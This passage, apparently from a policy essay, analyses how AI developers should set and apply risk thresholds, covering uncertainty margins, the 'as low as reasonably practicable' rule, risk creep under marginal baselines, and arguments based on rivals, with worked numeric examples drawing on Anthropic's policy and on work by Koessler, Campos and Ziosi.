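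The developer should also include uncertainty about its estimates in the calculation. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the base-model risk is really 0.5 percent instead of 0.05 percent. The average is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095 percent, which raises the chance of any severe failure from 0.17 to about 0.21 percent, above the limit. This calculation is a simple way to set the size of a safety margin. A developer that can't say how wrong its estimate might be would struggle to justify a claim that it is within the limit.

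Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. That still seems right for the limit on the chance of a failure, because a calculated total of 0.19 percent is poor evidence that the risk is below 0.2 percent. A developer could reasonably make the limit on losses strict now, since it depends less on guesses about rare events.

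### Does a budget encourage risk?

A developer with a total risk of 0.17 percent and a limit of 0.2 percent may conclude that it can take on another 0.03 percent. Describing risk as a budget encourages this conclusion. Campos and colleagues write that developers may "spend" risk up to their tolerance.

Other industries deal with this by setting two thresholds. Risk above the higher one is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". In the 12-product example, suppose a new filter costs 50,000 dollars a year and cuts the base-model risk from 0.05 to 0.04 percent. The filter reduces the expected loss by 0.01 percent of 1.2 billion dollars, or 120,000 dollars a year, so the developer should buy it even if the risk is already within the developer's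 limits.

Critics call this rule vague, and Koessler and colleagues note complaints that it makes companies too cautious and holds back innovation. A developer can make the rule more definite by stating in advance how much it will pay to avoid a given amount of expected harm. It can also require each new product to justify its own risk, so that being under the limit is never enough reason to release it. Any unused risk allowance should expire at the end of the year, because taking less risk one year doesn't make the next year's victims any better off.

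The people who want to release a product shouldn't have the final say on how risky it is. Campos and colleagues recommend that the senior managers who make risk decisions be separate from the experts who advise and challenge them, with independent auditors to check both. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive presumably knows the risks well, but is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

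### How small increases add up

Many developers judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as a rival's model, the developer's own previous model or what people can do without AI. If people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, holding back a model may achieve little and deprive others of its benefits.

When developers compare their models only with recent ones, the baseline can rise with each release. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk across the industry grows this way without anyone noticing. Suppose developers accept any model that is at most 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one available, and they start from a yearly risk of 0.05 percent. After 24 increases of 10 percent, the risk is 0.05 × 1.1²⁴, or about 0.49 percent, nearly ten times the starting level. The same developers would probably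 have refused that increase in a single release.

Marginal comparisons can also make a large risk seem to belong to nobody. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker uses one of them to cause a disaster. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company can truthfully say its own model adds nothing to the risk, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew their models.

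European transport regulators use a rule that new systems must be at least as safe as existing ones. Under such a rule, an AI developer's total risk could still grow with the number of its systems. If the developer in the example added 12 more products, each as safe as the first 12, its chance of any severe failure would rise from 0.17 to 0.29 percent, and the loss from a base-model fault would double to 2.4 billion dollars.

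A fixed baseline avoids both problems. For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The suggested comparison is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so a dangerous ability still counts after several rivals have it too. A developer can use marginal risk to predict what a release would change, but it should measure its total risk against a fixed baseline.

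### What about rivals?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It abandoned this approach in 2026. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

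Whether a pause would increase the overall risk depends on where the customers go. Suppose the developer in the example withdraws all 12 products, which carry a total risk of 0.17 percent a year, and a rival's equivalents carry 0.5 percent. If risk is proportional to use, the withdrawal increases the overall risk when more than about a third of the use moves to the rival. It reduces the risk if less than that moves because customers wait or do without, or if the rival's products are about as safe.

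This argument counts against pausing, but not against calculating the total risk. Few customers would leave because a developer released its base model in stages, added a second safeguard or published an estimate of its combined risk. A developer also has an interest in believing that its rivals are more dangerous, so it should have to show evidence for this.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must explain those comparisons, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the comparisons play a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These rules make the argument easier to check, but the required approvers are all part of Anthropic's own governance.

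A limit for the whole industry would remove much of the problem. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators have the best claim to set one, and Anthropic also favours outside oversight of all leading developers. A regulator could divide the limit among developers through tradable allowances, as it could for satellites, but it would first need risk estimates that are comparable between companies. It would also need each developer's list of shared parts. Two rivals may use the same hosting company or training data without knowing it, and a regulator with both lists could work out how much damage a single fault would do to the customers of both.
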